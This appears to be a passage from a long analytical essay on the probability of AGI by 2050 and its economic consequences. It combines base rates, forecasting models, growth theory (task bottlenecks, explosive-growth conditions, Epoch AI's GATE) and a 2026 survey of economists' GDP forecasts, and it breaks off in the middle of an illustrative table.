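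Another approach asks how far to trust the model. Let w be the chance that the model is broadly right. Round the slowdown-adjusted forecast above to 90%, and fall back on the 6% base rate if the model is wrong:

P(by 2050) = 0.90w + 0.06(1 − w)

| Trust in the model | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 69% |

Each extra ten percentage points of trust in the model raises the forecast by about eight points. LEAP's 40% corresponds to trust of about 40%, even if no panellist reasoned that way. The forecast also depends on the fallback probability. Someone who rejects the model still knows what AI can do today, and may think another route to AGI has a fair chance. With equal trust in the model and the fallback, raising the fallback from 6% to 30% gives a forecast of 60%.

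Modellers don't fully trust their own models either. In January 2026 Eli Lifland put his median for the automated coder about 1.5 years later than his model's, and his median for AI that outdoes top experts about 1.5 years earlier than the model's. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he chose the earlier date for expert-beating AI because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Such corrections are reasonable, but they make the published date partly a personal judgement, even when it comes with a detailed model.

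### Epoch AI's 2023 review

In 2023, Epoch AI separated forecasts based on explicit models from those based on people's judgement, then divided the models into inside and outside views. The inside-view models generally gave earlier dates, with medians of 2052 and 2064, while all three outside-view models had medians after 2100. The judgement-based forecasts were mostly earlier still.

Eight staff members then weighted the forecasts by how far they trusted them.

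| Models | Average weight | By 2050 | Judgements | Average weight | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 47% | Samotsvety | 40% | 60% |
| Davidson's priors | 28% | 11% | Metaculus | 23% | 63% |
| Economic growth modes | 16% | 8% | Cotra's own forecast | 17% | 60% |
| Rate of discoveries | 3% | 8% | Karnofsky | 12% | 44% |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 25% | AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 8% | 40% |
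| **Combined** | | **27%** | **Combined** | | **57%** |

Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities, because the models start from different assumptions, and took the geometric mean of the odds for the judgements. For 2050, the choice of rule mattered less than the weights, although Epoch AI warned that it could matter even more. Using the figures in the table, averaging the probabilities gives about 29% for the models and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 24%, while both rules give about 57% for the judgements. The eight staff gave Cotra's model weights ranging from 14% to 83%. With the same five models, the most sceptical person's weights would give about 16% by 2050, and the most favourable person's about 41%.

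The review describes the models as roughly a prior and the judgements as a posterior, the probability after someone has considered all the evidence. Going from 27% to 57% multiplies the odds by about 3.6. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the forecasters had distrusted the models or accepted them with different inputs, but thought most had relied on recent progress in machine learning. Averaging 27% with 57% would count Cotra's work twice, because she based her personal forecast on an updated version of her own model.

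### Why nobody can calibrate the weights

Weather forecasters can learn from thousands of outcomes how much to trust each model, but there are no such outcomes for AGI, as Sarma and colleagues stress in RAND's 2026 assessment. They find no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers, who know the field, against superforecasters, who know how to forecast. A single team or individual usually builds each influential forecasting model, and outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors.

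Sarma and colleagues rate signals by how consistent and independent they are. They rate trends in computing power, investment and the shift towards earlier dates "high", the continuation of scaling laws "medium", and specific dates for AGI "low". They advise planners to examine the theory of progress behind each forecast instead of treating each one as an independent data point to average.

The "high" rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems too generous. Surveys, platforms and models have all moved the same way, but the people behind them have watched the same AI systems improve, and many read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks can produce correlated errors. They also repeat Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about experts' predictions, but their main point still holds because the lack of outcomes alone leaves the weights unvalidated.

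### Current estimates

Panels and surveys already reflect what their members know about base rates and models, so combining all three would count some evidence twice. It is better to combine only base rates and models, which gave 48% when trusted equally, and to pool the panels separately as a check. With 42% for LEAP's two groups, 60% for AI Impacts' HLMI and an assumed 85% for Metaculus by 2050, the average is 62% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 65%. Without Metaculus, whose forecasters may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, both methods give 51%. The choice of panels therefore affects the result several times as much as the choice of method.

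A probability of about 50% is defensible for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work by 2050, as is anything from roughly 35% to 70%. That range corresponds to giving the models between one-third and three-quarters of the weight in the combined estimate. The AI Futures Project publishes no figure for 2050, so its entry in the table is extrapolated from its forecasts for earlier years.

| Source | Method | What has to exist | Chance by 2050 |
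|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's formula, updated to 2026 | Base rate | AI that does virtually any cognitive task at human cost | 6% counting years, 11% counting research effort |
| AI Impacts, 2023 answers | Survey of researchers | Machines able to do every occupation | About 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), 2026 | Expert panel | AI on sale that beats top professionals at most non-physical work | About 40% |
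| LEAP, 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | About 44% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Survey of researchers | Machines able to do every task, if science suffers no major disruption | 54–65% |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | Company leader's judgement | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Above 50%, with a median of about 2030 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Group of skilled forecasters | AI that passes a very hard Turing test | 63% |
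| Direct Approach, 2023 | Computing model | Transformative AI, if past trends continue | 70% |
| Scott Alexander | Personal judgement | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | At least 75% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Open forecasting platform | One system that passes four tests, including robotics | Above 75% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Model plus judgement | AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at full speed | Probably 90% or more |

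## How AGI would change economic growth, according to growth models

Even someone certain that AGI will exist by 2050 needs a model of the economy to predict how fast output would then grow, and existing models give very different answers. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, finds that AI will raise productivity only modestly, while in one of two simulations by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, incomes become infinite around 2060. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Acemoglu estimated the effects of AI as it was in the early 2020s, whereas the simulation eventually lets machines take over every task.

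### Adding up the tasks AI makes cheaper

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, treats the economy as a set of tasks. AI lowers the cost of some of them, and he adds up the savings with a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting:

productivity gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

The gain from AI is in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital used does not explain. For example, if AI cut costs by 14% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, TFP would rise by 0.7%. Acemoglu's 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain at a similar level, no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

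Acemoglu used existing estimates of which tasks AI could affect and how much it helped people do them, so he assumed neither AGI nor AI that makes discoveries. He thought even 0.71% might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while some later gains would have to come from tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

Other economists have made similar calculations. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report that Aghion and Bunel got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, starting from the tasks that GPT-4 could do with other software. Filippucci, Gal and Schief got 0.25 to 0.6. These estimates also concern AI far short of AGI, so none of them is a forecast of growth after AGI arrives.

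The formula can give large gains. If AI halved the cost of tasks worth half of GDP, the gain would be 25%, or 2.3% a year for ten years. But the formula is accurate only for small changes. If AI cut all costs by 80%, the formula would give a gain of 80%, whereas an economy that could make everything for a fifth of the cost could make five times as much, a gain of 400%.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

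The gain could exceed fivefold if people could substitute cheap tasks for expensive ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do so. At zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle wheels and frames. At any value below 1, scarce tasks limit total output.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume an elasticity below 1 in a model where machines do a share β of tasks and people do the rest:

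Y = A[β^(1−ρ)K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, A is general productivity, K is capital, L is labour, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Now let machines become so plentiful that the automated tasks cost nothing. The term with K^ρ shrinks to zero, and output depends only on the tasks that people still do. Compared with an economy in which people did everything, output has risen by a factor of

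(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where f = 1 − β is the share of the original costs that went on tasks people still have to do.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Rise in output, σ = 0 | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 | Rise in output, σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02-fold | 1.04-fold | 1.07-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 25-fold | 214-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | About 2,150-fold |

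The 25-fold rise is the product of two fivefold rises. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 80% of tasks free raises output fivefold even if the people doing the other 20% work as before, because the free tasks can partly replace theirs. Workers whose tasks were automated then move to the remaining 20%, so each of those tasks has five times as many workers, which raises output fivefold again. At an elasticity of zero, output rises only if workers can move to the remaining tasks.

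A definition of AGI that leaves out physical work therefore implies a smaller gain. If non-physical tasks made up half of costs, AI that did them all at no cost would multiply output by two to four, for elasticities of substitution between tasks from 0 to 0.5. High-level machine intelligence, which includes physical tasks, would leave far fewer bottlenecks. An economist who combines a date from LEAP's forecast with a growth rate from a model of full automation is using two different definitions of AI.

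The larger numbers in the table should also be discounted because no task becomes completely free. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that if AI adds at most nine times the existing input to each task, output can't rise more than tenfold, even if AI can do every task. They calculated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

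The elasticity of substitution between tasks is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States, and Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5. Neither directly measures how well one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti explain that firms can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, so capital can replace labour even where tasks are poor substitutes. The elasticity between tasks could therefore be lower than these estimates, which would make the bottlenecks worse.

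### A higher level of output or faster growth

The effect of a 25-fold rise in output on annual growth depends on how long the rise takes. Spread over ten years, it adds about 38% a year to output, but over forty years it adds only 8.4%. A fivefold rise adds 17.5% a year over ten years and 4.1% over forty. Once the rise is complete, growth returns to the rate it would have had anyway. Economists call a one-time rise like this a level effect, and a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect.

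Automation can sustain growth as long as it keeps extending to new tasks. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces long-run growth of about 2% a year, even with no other technical progress. Growth of 30% a year would require automating about 12% of the remaining tasks each year. In their example, people end up doing a vanishing share of tasks but still earn about two-thirds of income, because the tasks they do are essential and relatively expensive.

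This type of growth stops if some tasks can never be automated. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth accelerates only after automation has reached the vast majority of such weak links.

### When AI does the research

Growth could speed up for much longer if AI also produced new ideas. Economists describe research with an idea production function, such as the research equation that Davidson used. A more general version is

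(dA/dt)/A = δR^λA^(−h)

Here A is productivity, R is investment in research, and h is 1 − φ in Davidson's notation. A higher h means ideas get harder to find more quickly. The exponent λ is below 1 if doubling research in a given year less than doubles that year's progress, for instance because teams duplicate work.

In the long run, each doubling of research input raises productivity by a factor of 2^(λ/h). Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/h to be about 0.32 for the American economy, from work by Bloom and colleagues, so a doubling raises productivity by about 25%. They write output as Y = AK^b, where K now includes every input that investment can increase. When K and research input both double, output rises by a factor of 2^(b + λ/h). Growth accelerates if

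b + λ/h > 1

because output then more than doubles, which pays for an even larger expansion of inputs in the next round. With λ/h at 0.32, the threshold for b is 0.68.

| Who or what does the work | b | Output after inputs double | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with machines as 30% of inputs | 0.30 | 1.54-fold | Needs more people to continue |
| AI and machines, as 60% of inputs | 0.60 | 1.89-fold | Investment alone can't sustain it |
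| AI and machines, as all inputs | 1.00 | 2.50-fold | Accelerates |

The same equation can explain both roughly steady growth in the past and explosive growth after AGI. Investment can build more machines but not more people, so b has stayed well below the threshold until now. With AGI, investment could also build AI workers, which would raise b. Growth could then explode even if ideas keep getting harder to find, provided land, energy and work that only humans can do together make up less than about a third of inputs.

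In an AI company with a fixed supply of chips, b is zero, so an intelligence explosion requires λ/h alone to exceed 1, which is the same as the earlier condition that λ + φ exceed 1. The economy-wide estimate of λ/h is only 0.32, although the value for AI software could be quite different. A forecaster could consistently reject a software-only explosion and still expect explosive growth once AI can build factories and more chips.

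The strongest objection is that the calculation treats b as fixed. If people still do some tasks, and other tasks are poor substitutes for them, the human tasks take up a growing share of costs as everything else gets cheaper. This lowers the effective b, so an economy that began above the threshold can drop below it. Research can also have bottlenecks. AI might design a thousand drugs a day while clinical trials still take years. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones that suggests such constraints could limit growth even when AI automates research and development.

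Rapid growth doesn't strictly require new ideas, because companies can copy AI workers. At the hardware prices Erdil and Besiroglu used, a dollar buys about 2 × 10^18 operations a year. A human brain may perform about 3 × 10^22, so a digital worker that matched its efficiency would cost about $15,000. In their model, with technology held constant, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

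where s is the share of output that the economy invests. At $15,000, an investment share of 20% is enough, which is ordinary by historical standards. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so waiting just over eight years would make up for that difference. The calculation leaves out robots and any rise in chip prices as demand grows.

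### What theories of explosive growth predict

Growth economists have known for some time that such models can produce explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek review outcomes ranging from a moderate speed-up in growth to output that approaches infinity in finite time, and Korinek and Suh model the transition to AGI. The quantitative models are not all based on the same assumptions about AI. RAND, for instance, simulates a world where AI only assists people and one where it replaces workers completely, and treats the difference as an upper limit on the benefit.

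| Work | What AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2001 | Most jobs | Growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly 40% |
| Davidson, 2021 | Advanced enough for capital to replace labour | 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century |
| Korinek, 2024 | Reaches AGI | Productivity growth can exceed 18% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Replaces labour widely | About even odds of this and explosive growth by 2100 |
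| RAND | Replaces workers instead of assisting them | 3.8 points more GDP growth a year on average, 2.6 at the median |

The two probabilities in the table are not directly comparable. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson's 30% is conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, so it has to be multiplied by the probability of such AI to give an overall probability. Their own even odds are for both widespread automation and the growth that follows. Karger and colleagues describe those odds as conditional on the AI, which would make the overall probability lower than Erdil and Besiroglu intended. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak.

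They also caution that their models extend far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. The industrial economy has never had workers that factories could mass-produce, so a model can fit two centuries of data and still be wrong about an economy that does. The agreement between growth models is therefore useful evidence about the logic of automation but weaker evidence about how fast output would grow.

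### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's 2025 model *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) connects the growth equations to forecasts of computing power. Investment buys chips and funds research into better hardware and software. The resulting effective compute both trains AI that can do more tasks and runs the digital workers that do them. The economy then invests part of the extra output in more computing.

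The *GATE* paper (2025) gives hardware and software separate idea production functions of the type above, with limits on how efficient each can become. It also lets companies run an AI system for longer instead of training it more. In one example, running a system with a hundred times as much computation makes it as capable as one with ten times the training. The model includes the cost of expanding chip production quickly. An imaginary planner divides investment between computing and everything else to maximize the value of households' consumption over time.

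Epoch AI reports that automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times the recent 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) adds that growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that bottlenecks slowed growth so little.

The speed of automation helps to explain this. GATE's default setting for ρ is −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6. With that setting, the bottleneck formula implies that making 30% of tasks free would raise output about 2.5-fold. That would add 20% a year if it happened over five years, but only 3% a year over thirty. GATE's result therefore reflects its forecast of very fast automation as much as it reflects weak bottlenecks.

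Potlogea and Ho tested three changes that slow growth in the model. They supposed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt whether AI can do more than 30% of tasks, and that displaced workers never find other tasks. With all three in place, growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive near full automation. The explosive growth follows partly from the assumption, made in every simulation, that enough computing power eventually makes every task automatable, even when investors don't know it.

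The default simulation also forecast world growth of 23% in 2027. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* questioned this figure, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. GATE's recommended AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for Stargate. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as likely that investors see obstacles the model leaves out, and because investment drives AI progress in GATE, its dates are probably too early.

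GATE omits robots, shortages of training data and competition between companies. It also omits technical progress outside AI, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho therefore consider it overconfident to put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 below 1% or above 99%. That is a sensible use of such a model, though it leaves a very wide range of probabilities.

### How long the last tasks might take

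Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on how automation has worked in the past. They find that replacing a worker with a machine brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Within tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of their total factor productivity (TFP) growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

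They then let automation speed up the production of ideas, which leads to more automation. If AI follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. This is impossible in a real economy, so the model breaks down at that date. Even in this simulation, incomes become infinite only when machines take over the last human tasks.

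These results changed the debate by showing that growth can stay slow for decades even in a model with a powerful feedback loop. But the slow simulation assumes that automation keeps spreading at its historical pace, whereas AGI by definition could do most of the remaining cognitive tasks, so the simulation isn't a forecast of growth after AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 could accept the bottleneck equation and reject the historical rate of automation. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor blog, 2026) takes roughly this position. It notes that growth in the fastest simulation reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner.

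The historical estimates are also less reliable than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic", and they mark their March draft as preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), which discusses an earlier version, cites output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable only after 2100. Any particular date depends on those figures, although the weak-link argument doesn't.

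### The case for slow diffusion

All these models can overestimate growth if firms take a long time to use what AI can do. The best-known precedent is electrification. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't see their largest productivity gains until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity improved more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

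Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about AI, which they call a "normal technology". They consider electricity normal too, so the phrase doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy.

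AGI might spread faster than electricity because it could help with its own adoption. A company has to redesign work around a tool that does parts of a job, but could give a whole job to an AI that can do all of it. New firms could also start with AI workers and take customers from older ones. These arguments apply best to office work. A hospital would still have to deal with liability, patients who want a human doctor, and buildings designed for people.

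Growth could rise sharply even if adoption is slow. A 25-fold gain spread over forty years, roughly the time factories took to benefit fully from electricity, still adds 8.4% a year. Slow adoption alone would keep the extra growth below 2% a year only if that gain took more than 160 years. Growth would therefore change little by 2050 only if AGI arrived late, the total gain were fairly small, or adoption were much slower than electrification.

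Physical investment could cause much of the delay. AI workers need chips and electricity, and those doing physical work also need robots. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years between investing and getting new AI workers reduce growth only slightly. This result covers construction times but not a permanent shortage of land or energy, which would limit how far investment could raise output.

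Governments could limit growth by restricting large training runs, which would delay AGI, or by forbidding AI from doing certain jobs. In the bottleneck model, a law that permanently reserved 10% of tasks for people would cap the rise in output at tenfold if the elasticity were zero and 100-fold if it were 0.5. Output could still grow rapidly before reaching the cap.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because governments would want the money and military power that AI offers. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware would also make a ban harder to enforce. They compare such a ban to Britain's attempts to stop the export of textile machinery and skilled workers between the 1780s and 1840s, which smugglers defeated. That precedent concerns the spread of technology between countries, so it is weaker evidence about licensing rules within one, which can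 keep hospitals and courts from using a technology that everyone can buy.

A forecast for 2050 depends on both when AGI arrives and how quickly it is adopted. Suppose AGI raises output fivefold over twenty years, at a steady percentage rate. If it arrives in 2030, output in 2050 is five times what it would otherwise have been. If it arrives in 2045, output in 2050 is only about 50% higher, although annual growth by then is more than eight percentage points faster.

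## How economists build the probability of AGI into GDP forecasts

A growth model estimates what happens to output if AGI arrives, but a GDP forecast also has to allow for the possibility that it doesn't. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

expected growth = sum over scenarios of (chance of scenario × growth in that scenario)

Official forecasters publish a single baseline and don't say what chance of AGI it assumes. Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely each AI scenario was and how much growth they would expect in it, which are the two inputs to a probability-weighted forecast.

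### The 2026 survey

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average, and the team paid the experts $100 an hour. Participants estimated the probability that each of three scenarios would best match AI progress by the end of 2030. They then forecast the American economy around 2030 and 2050, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one had come true.

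| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive anywhere people can | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

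An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it. The AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, compared with the economists' 61%.

The economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 show how the weighted average works. Their median forecasts were 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one:

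0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The economists' median overall forecast was also 2.5%. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that their answers are roughly coherent. The rapid scenario contributes very little to the average, which would have been 2.3% if they had ruled that scenario out and kept the ratio of the other two probabilities the same.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the team contacted finished the survey. The team had hoped to include famous economists such as Nobel laureates, but only two of the final 69 economists came from that group. Those who took part were younger than the economists invited, more often European and less often published in leading journals. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and continent, which changed the results little. But people willing to spend eight hours on AI may hold different views from people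 of the same experience and continent who weren't, and reweighting can't correct for that. The team also listed 2,209 people in the AI industry and got answers from 30. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part suspects that the AI company staff who answered were those who expected the least from AI, which is plausible but untested.

### Growth, work and wealth by 2050

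| Group | Growth a year, 2045–2049 | The same, in the rapid scenario | 80% interval in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Every group's median forecast is far below explosive growth of 30% a year, even in the rapid scenario, where AI beats people at most tasks by 2030. The economists' 3.5% would still be unusual. American growth last exceeded that rate over a ten-year period from 1992 to 2001, according to Karger and colleagues. By 2050 the economy in the rapid scenario would be worth $54.7 trillion, 25% more than in the economists' overall forecast.

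The economists expect larger changes in work. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one was 62.6% in early 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 58.3% by 2050 overall and to 55% in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists expect unemployment to rise only to 6% in the same scenario. Both forecasts can be right if people whose work disappears stop looking for jobs, because official statistics don't count them as unemployed. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, expects participation of about 62% in 2050. AI explains only part of the gap between the CBO's forecast and the economists', because the economists expect 59.2% even if AI progress is slow.

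The median economist expects the richest 10% of households to own 75% of American wealth in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023. In the rapid scenario, the forecast is 80%, a share last reached in 1939. The economists also expect workers' share of output to fall from about 55% to 45% in that scenario, although they still expect the median household's real income to rise. Superforecasters expect rapid progress to make almost no difference to the richest 10%'s share of wealth, which they forecast at 74.5% overall and 75% in the rapid scenario.

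The spread around these medians is wide. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for labor force participation in 2050, the middle 80% in the rapid scenario ran from 45% to 65%. About one-seventh of the probability was below 45%, a level at which tens of millions more people would be out of the workforce.

In their written explanations, the economists most often said that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing, trade wars, falling immigration and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some feared that rapid progress would cause unrest, or put so many people out of work that GDP suffered. Several doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it. That precedent is less convincing because no developed economy has had machines that could replace most workers. Karger and colleagues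 acknowledge that participants may have relied too much on history, because the survey's interface displayed past data prominently next to each question.

### From a scenario for 2030 to AGI by 2050

The 14% probability that the economists assigned to the rapid-progress scenario is not their probability of AGI by 2050. An economist certain that AGI would arrive in 2035 could, without contradiction, give that scenario a probability of zero. The scenario also requires capable robots, which LEAP's definition of AGI does not.

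If the rapid scenario counts as AGI, and AGI has the 40% chance by 2050 that LEAP's experts imply, then rapid progress accounts for 14 of those 40 percentage points. The other 26 come from futures in which progress is slow or moderate up to 2030 and AGI arrives after that but by 2050. This would happen in about 30% of the slow and moderate futures (0.26/0.86). The survey has no question that separates the futures in which AGI arrives late from those in which it never arrives.

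The survey therefore understates how much economists think AGI would change growth. Their forecasts for 2050 under slow and moderate progress already include some growth from AGI that arrives in the 2030s or 2040s. If they expect 3.5% growth whenever AGI exists by 2050, and give that a 40% chance, their overall forecast of 2.5% implies the following growth without AGI:

(2.5 − 0.40 × 3.5) / 0.60 ≈ 1.8

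AGI would then add about 1.7 percentage points to growth, rather than the one point between the economists' overall and rapid forecasts. But many other combinations of probability and added growth would produce the same forecast. An economist who gave AGI a 10% chance and expected it to raise growth from 2% to 7% would also forecast an average of 2.5%. Readers can't infer the probability of AGI from a single growth forecast unless they also know how much growth the forecaster expects AGI to add.

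Forecasting growth only for certain years also loses information. One economist explained that growth would be fastest while industries were adopting AI and would fall once they had finished. If output grew fivefold between 2030 and 2045 and growth then settled at 2% a year, the correct forecast for 2045 to 2049 would be 2%. Someone who thought AI would change nothing could give the same forecast, although the economy would be several times larger.

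### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

If economists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, better evidence about AI should bring their GDP forecasts together. If they disagree about what capable AI does to an economy, it won't. Karger and colleagues measured this by splitting up the variance of the economists' pooled forecasts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

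They then divided each part into the uncertainty that individual forecasters expressed and the disagreement between them.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
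| One forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from the uncertainty each economist reports in their own forecasts. Of the rest, for growth up to 2029, disagreement about what happens in a given scenario accounts for roughly fifty times as much as disagreement about which scenario will occur.

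The result is so lopsided because economists expect rapid progress to raise growth only modestly. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises a GDP forecast by only 0.13 points. The middle half of the forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

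The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which collects published estimates and the assumptions behind them. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he argued that forecasters disagree mainly about future AI capabilities and much less about adoption or how well AI can substitute for people. The estimates he collected support this. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year assumes that AI affects 4.6% of tasks within a decade, while Korinek and Suh get growth of 18% a year by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the paper on Epoch AI's GATE model, said he didn't expect the 30% growth that the model produced with some reasonable settings.

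Cunningham compared modellers who had each chosen what kind of AI to assume, whereas Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three descriptions, so they can both be right about their own evidence. Published models differ mostly because they assume different kinds of AI, but people who accept the same description of AI in 2030 still disagree about its effects.

One weakness of Karger and colleagues' method is that it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked economists for full ranges only overall and in the rapid scenario. The method therefore counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about economics. Economists differ more on this than on anything else about AI, with the middle half giving slow progress a probability anywhere from 17% to 60%. But growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 differ by only 0.6 points between the two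 scenarios, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes a GDP forecast by just 0.26 points. Another weakness is that the method caps the pooled growth distributions at 10% a year, which reduces the variance contributed by anyone who expects explosive growth.

The result for 2050 is much less secure than the result for 2030. Two people who both assume rapid progress up to 2030 may disagree about what follows, with one expecting progress to stall and the other expecting AI to run most companies by 2050. Karger and colleagues' calculation treats the difference between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, although it is largely about AI. Bayesian Investor says this happened with his own forecast. He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, so the choice of scenario barely affected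 his forecast for 2050.

Cunningham also doubts that capability and adoption can be separated as far ahead as 2050, because new firms staffed by AI could replace slow adopters. Karger and colleagues' conclusion is therefore persuasive for the next few years, but Cunningham may still be right about 2050. To settle the question, researchers would have to describe AI in 2050 to forecasters and ask them to predict economic growth in that scenario.

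### What a median leaves out

An invented forecast shows how much a median can hide. Suppose a forecaster sees three possibilities for the next twenty years.

| Outcome | Chance | Growth a year | Contribution to the mean | Output after 20 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 60% | 2% | 1.2 points | 1.5 |
| AGI with modest effects | 35% | 3.5% | 1.2 points | 2.0 |
| AGI with explosive effects | 5% | 20% | 1.0 points | 38.3 |

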